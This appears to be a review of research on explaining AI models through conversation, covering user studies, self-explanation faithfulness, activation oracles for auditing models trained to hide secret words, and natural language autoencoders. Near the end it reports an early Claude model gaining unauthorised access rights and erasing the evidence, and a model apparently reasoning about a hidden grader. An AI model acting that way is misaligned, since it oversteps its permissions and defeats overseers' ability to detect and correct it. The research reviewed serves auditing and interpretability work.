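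Someone who answered "cannot tell" to every question would have scored 60%, more than either group that saw only the explanation. A system could therefore raise scores just by making people more suspicious. Indiscriminate suspicion cannot fully explain the gains, though, because it would have lowered accuracy on the questions that people could answer. Explanation Navigator raised that accuracy from 67.6% to 80.4% for feature importance and by 13.4 points for curves.

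Some of the improvement over the explanation alone may still have come from the extra time users spent and the instructions they saw. People who used Explanation Navigator spent an average of 16.2 minutes on the study, compared with 10.1 minutes for those without a chatbot. They also saw a page that told them to find out what the explanation could and could not show, with examples of questions to ask.

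The restricted chatbot is a fairer comparison, because its users received the same instructions and took 15.7 minutes. Explanation Navigator users still did better on out-of-scope questions, by 16.0 points for feature importance and 26.3 for curves. This result, the trial's most convincing, suggests that people learn the limits of one explanation better when they also see another that answers their question.

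The trial did not include an ordinary chatbot that answers questions without discussing the limits of the explanation on screen. Xuan and colleagues left it out because it had already failed to correct people in the interviews, but nine interviews are too few to estimate how much worse it would have done. People still got more than a third of the out-of-scope questions wrong a few minutes after using Explanation Navigator.

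### Four outcomes that need separate tests

These experiments seem to disagree about whether conversation helps, partly because they measured different things.

| Outcome | Main evidence | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction | Barbu and colleagues | Users rated a chatbot as easier and clearer than a dashboard, but did not trust it more |
| Answers found with the assistant present | TalkToModel and SimXAI studies | Better conversational systems helped people find more correct answers |
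| Knowledge retained without the assistant | Zhang and colleagues; Xuan and colleagues; Kruschel and colleagues | Better than reading or an explanation alone; no measurable advantage over written questions and answers |
| Decisions when the AI is wrong | He and colleagues | Worse than with no explanations; with the GPT-4 agent, also worse than with a dashboard |

Satisfaction is a poor substitute for the other three measures. Explanation Navigator greatly improved people's scores but did not significantly change how easy they found the explanations to understand. In the loan experiment, people who found the explanations more useful were more likely to give up a correct answer.

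Conversation helps most consistently when people need to find a particular fact. In the small healthcare study by Barbu and colleagues, four of five participants identified the feature that mattered most for a given patient when they used the chatbot. When they used the dashboard to answer the same question about another patient, all five instead named the feature that mattered most across patients. The chatbot's reply covered only the patient they had asked about, while the dashboard showed the patient's ranking and the overall ranking side by side.

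Tests of retained knowledge are better evidence that a person has learned something, because people take them without the assistant. All of the tests here took place in the same session as the conversation, so they don't show what people remembered a day or a week later.

The evidence on decisions is the thinnest, although it comes closest to the real-world outcomes that the Microsoft researchers wanted studies to measure. Researchers also have not settled how to measure these decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the measures in use, finds little research on whether they are valid across different domains. One of them, the self-reliance score, ignores every case in which the person's first answer was wrong. Explanation Navigator's effect on decisions is untested, because its users learned to recognize what an explanation could not tell them but never had to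 decide whether to follow the AI's advice.

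## Asking about a language model: tools for lay users and researchers in 2026

In most of the experiments so far, people asked about a small prediction model, and separate software computed the explanation. Someone who wants to understand a chatbot can usually ask only the chatbot itself. In 2023, lawyers in New York got into trouble for filing a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real and available in legal databases.

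*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) uses this episode to argue that a chatbot's account of its own output is not an explanation in the usual technical sense. When a user asks for a reason, the model runs again and predicts more plausible text, without access to any record of the training data, parameters or activations that produced the first answer. (Activations are the numbers a neural network computes while it processes an input.) Asking for the answer and the reason in one prompt may improve the answer, but the reason still isn't based on such a record. Sarkar calls these replies "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

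He considers it theoretically impossible for them to reflect that process, but this claim is probably too strong. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) points out that the same network produces both the answer and the explanation, so it could in principle simulate its own behavior. The network might also explain its answer correctly without any self-knowledge, if both the answer and the explanation imitate what people do. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

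Madsen and colleagues tested models' explanations of their own answers by checking whether the models then behaved as the explanations implied. In one example, Llama 2 rejected a résumé for a senior software job. When asked for a small edit that would change its answer, it replaced a biology degree with one in computer science. The researchers submitted the edited résumé in a new session, where the model could not see the earlier exchange. It answered "yes", so the explanation passed. They used similar tests for lists of important words, since removing the words on an accurate list should leave the model unable to answer.

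The results depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation. When the models judged whether film reviews were positive, counterfactual explanations were the most faithful type for Llama 2, lists of important words for Mistral, and blacked-out text for Falcon 40B. A user has no way to know which type is most faithful for their model and task. These models are also old. Passing the test is limited evidence that an explanation is faithful, since many edits to a résumé might change the decision without revealing what drove it.

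The problem persists in later work. In a 2026 experiment, Hong and Roth found that GPT-4's explanations raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still treats an explanation's faithfulness as something to measure separately from its readability and persuasiveness.

Sarkar still wants chatbots to give reasons. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula needs to know what it does, and how the network produced it hardly matters. He proposes that a chatbot state that it cannot explain its own behavior, then offer arguments for and against its answer. That would serve the lawyers better than false reassurance, but he did not test whether users would heed it.

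### Simpler explanations for lay users

Another approach is to measure what happens inside the model and have a second model describe the measurements. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application that does this for OLMo-2, an openly available language model with 7 billion parameters. Feldhus also led the earlier work on InterroLang.

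ELIA has three pages of interactive charts. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the first page shows that "France" influenced the output most. The second compares the prompt's activations with averages for 120 kinds of task and finds a close match with naming capitals. The third traces patterns of activity from layer to layer, including some that respond to countries and geography. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL, receives an image of each chart and a summary of the data, then writes an explanation in English or German.

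The application also checks these explanations. Qwen2.5-VL lists the factual claims in its own text, and software compares the numerical ones with the data. In Eidt and Feldhus's tests, 628 of 667 claims (94%) passed. This pass rate measures response-to-tool faithfulness leniently, because Qwen2.5-VL also judges the less numerical claims. For example, it approved a statement that the early layers encode the basic elements of the text because this is a "well-established general principle". Such a claim could pass whether or not it was true of OLMo-2 on that prompt.

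Eighteen computer science undergraduates tried ELIA for about an hour. They rated the interactive charts highly but found the heatmap of influential words confusing. They also answered three multiple-choice questions per page. Novices got 95% right, students with intermediate experience 98%, and experts 100%.

Eidt and Feldhus take the small gap between novices and experts as a sign that ELIA lowers the barrier to understanding. But nobody answered the questions without the written explanations, so the scores may only mean that the questions were easy. Participants also often relied on the researcher in the room for context. The ratings show that these students liked exploring the charts, but not whether they could predict what OLMo-2 would do next, whether they would notice a wrong explanation, or how people without a computing background would manage.

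Some of the students wanted explanations that adapted to their level. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) studied a slider that lets readers switch a chatbot's answer between five levels of complexity. Sixteen people, most with a background in research and science or engineering, used it to read about unfamiliar scientific topics. Thirteen valued the control it gave them. With an ordinary chatbot, people often had to describe their preferred level in a follow-up message, and one said the model misjudged how much they understood.

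Ten participants wanted the levels to be more distinct, but the models had trouble making them so. Panigrahi and August asked several models to answer 98 scientific questions at levels from college student to senior researcher. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning, increased the share of unfamiliar words at every step up in level for 46% of the questions. GPT-5.1 did so for 5%, although its answers nearly always got longer. Using a wider range of levels, from child to expert, raised the best result to 80%. Newer models may do better.

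The slider changed answers to questions about science, and the study did not measure faithfulness. Simpler wording makes an explanation easier to read but no more faithful to the model's computation. GPT-4's explanation about the BLT in Casablanca was already easy to follow, and a version for children would lead to the same wrong guess about pork belly. Simplifying can make an explanation more misleading if it removes a condition, such as the "everything else the same" in a counterfactual explanation.

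### A model that acts as a teacher

In June 2025, Kim and colleagues proposed "agentic interpretability", in which a teacher-like model would work out what the user needs, rather than leaving that to the user as a slider does. The model might detect a misconception, for instance, and choose the next example accordingly.

This could help most when the user does not know what to ask. In the interviews that led to Explanation Navigator, some people misread an explanation and saw no reason to question it. A good teacher would catch the mistake. Kim and colleagues also think models may develop concepts that no human has, and that people could learn these only in steps matched to what they already understand. They imagine a chess program that identifies which ideas a player has mastered, sets puzzles slightly beyond those ideas, and gradually introduces a strategy unknown to human players.

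The paper's proposal for researchers is more adventurous. A researcher would alter parts of the network while talking to the model, and the model would try to explain the resulting changes. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with evidence the researcher could see. All of these examples are hypothetical, and the paper reports no experiments.

The user's replies become part of the method, so two people who ask about the same behavior may get different explanations. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues argue in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) that this makes the results hard to reproduce, compare or trace to a specific cause. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and suggest using language models as a cheap, imperfect stand-in for users during development.

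The objection is more serious for auditing than for teaching. To test teaching, researchers can randomly assign people to a conversation or a written guide and give everyone the same test afterward, as several of the earlier experiments did. The average result is meaningful even if no two conversations match. In auditing, though, a second auditor must be able to check a particular finding, which might never come up if the second conversation goes differently.

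To teach users about its behavior, a model also needs information about what causes that behavior. Kim and colleagues concede that models often lack this information, and hope that the user and the model can work it out together. Their proposal is therefore open to Sarkar's objection unless the model can use measurements of its own internals.

### How an activation oracle works

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Earlier versions handled narrow tasks. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on a wider mix of tasks so that researchers could ask about almost anything.

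Suppose a researcher has a model that gives hints about a secret word but will not say it. The procedure has four steps:

1. The researcher runs this target model on a prompt and records its activations at one layer, typically halfway through the network. Each token yields a long list of numbers, or vector.
2. The researcher writes a separate prompt for the oracle, with a placeholder for each vector and a question such as "What is the secret word?"
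3. Near the start of the oracle's network, software adds each recorded vector to the oracle's own activations at the matching placeholder.
4. The oracle writes an answer in ordinary language.

The addition in the third step follows a simple formula:

new activation = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖

Here *h* is the oracle's activation at the placeholder, *v* is the vector from the target model, and ‖ ‖ is a vector's length. The formula keeps the direction of *v* but rescales it to the length of *h*, so that vectors from different sources have a similar strength.

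The oracle starts as a copy of the original model from before anyone trained it to keep a secret. Karvonen and colleagues then train it on about a million examples with known answers, none of which involve a model with a secret. In some examples, the oracle answers questions about the instructions a model received. In others, it answers yes/no questions about a text, and in the rest it predicts the words that came before or after the recorded activations.

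The oracles nevertheless recovered some secrets. On one set of models, they named the hidden word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examines a model's internals, though most of their answers were still wrong. Across four auditing tasks, they matched or beat all such methods, and on three of the four they also matched or beat methods that only question the model from outside. These results are impressive for a tool that needs little adjustment between tasks. Karvonen and colleagues also found that simply prompting the model worked well for detecting hallucinations, so an oracle may add little when a model is not hiding anything.

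### Missed secrets and misplaced confidence

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an oracle can get worse when it is trained on activations from the model it will examine. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained oracles on those copies.

In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model identified the hidden word 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for oracles trained on a copy hiding a different word and 35% for those trained on a copy hiding the same word. The differences were smaller for copies trained to refuse questions about their secret. The 94% is not comparable with Karvonen and colleagues' 21%, which came from a different model and set of words.

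A simple classifier could still identify the word from the oracle's activations, and undoing the extra training in some of its middle layers made the correct answer more likely. The oracle had apparently learned to leave the word out of its answer. This evidence comes from one model and five words, and training the oracle on the original model, as Karvonen and colleagues do, avoids this particular problem. Still, an auditor should not take an oracle's failure to mention something as proof that it is absent.

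An auditor also needs to know which answers to believe. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares ways of estimating how reliable an answer is for four oracles, each tested on 6,000 samples with 20 possible secret words. The table's confidence columns give the chance that a correct answer received a higher confidence score than an incorrect one, so at 50% the score is no better than chance at telling them apart.

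| Target model and oracle | Correct, free answer | Correct, choosing from 20 words | Confidence the oracle wrote | Agreement over 20 answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 52% | 83% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 40% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 50% | 72% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 53% | 89% |

Asking an oracle how confident it was did not help in judging whether its answer was right. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, although it was right in about one case in five. Asking the question 20 times and checking how often the answers agreed worked much better.

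Giving the oracle a list of possible words improved its accuracy and produced the most informative confidence scores. In free answers, it often wrote a generic word such as "secret" even when it could pick the right one from a list. But an auditor looking for an unknown objective has no such list. Torrielli and colleagues also cite Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), who tried oracles on safety tasks and found about half of the free answers too vague to check.

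### Descriptions without a question

A natural language autoencoder also turns activations into words, but does not take a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the method in 2026. It consists of two language models. The first receives an activation vector *h* and writes a description, and the second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards the pair for making the error as small as possible:

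error = ‖*h* − rebuilt *h*‖²

Nobody has to supply the correct description, because a good one should contain enough information to recover the original numbers. But the description covers whatever helps recover those numbers, so users who want to know why a model gave an answer, or to ask a follow-up question, have to search the descriptions themselves or give them to another language model.

Anthropic uses the method to audit its Claude models before release. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview gained access rights it should not have had and then removed the evidence. The descriptions of its activations characterized the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers found cases in which the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither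 the prompt nor its output mentioned.

The descriptions also contain many false claims. Bazzani and Mossing reduced these in Qwen3-8B by adding a short final stage of training in which a language model rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. When they applied these rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Longer training on the rebuilding task kept reducing the error, but the descriptions became less informative about some things an auditor would want to know, such as how the model had solved a math problem.

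They had the least success with a question users often ask, which is what would have changed the answer. In one test, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions in which a mark beside an option sometimes gave a misleading hint. A language model read the descriptions and judged whether the hint had caused a wrong answer. The accuracy of these judgments stopped improving early in training, and none of the researchers' changes to the method clearly helped. They cite a separate 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several ways of reading activations, including this one, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behavior. For now, users who want to know what would have changed an answer may do better to edit the prompt and run the model again.

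### Use by people and use in audits

The main experiments on activation oracles and natural language autoencoders compared answers with known secrets or had language models grade them. They did not test whether either tool improves people's understanding of a model. Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B could infer facts about a text's author, such as their native language, more accurately from the descriptions than from the text. But that test used a language model as the reader, not a person, and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did better with the text alone.

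There is also little evidence that conversation adds anything here. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' tasks, an AI agent used an oracle's answers to work out how training had changed a model. Letting the agent ask follow-up questions did not improve its score, so the researchers limited it to one. A person might make better use of follow-up questions, but nobody has shown this.

Anthropic's auditors don't need the descriptions to be as reliable as a user would, because they can treat a suspicious description as a lead and check it against the transcript. A user who receives a wrong explanation may have nothing to compare it with. Even auditors can't describe every token of a long transcript, because, as Bazzani and Mossing note, this takes too much compute.
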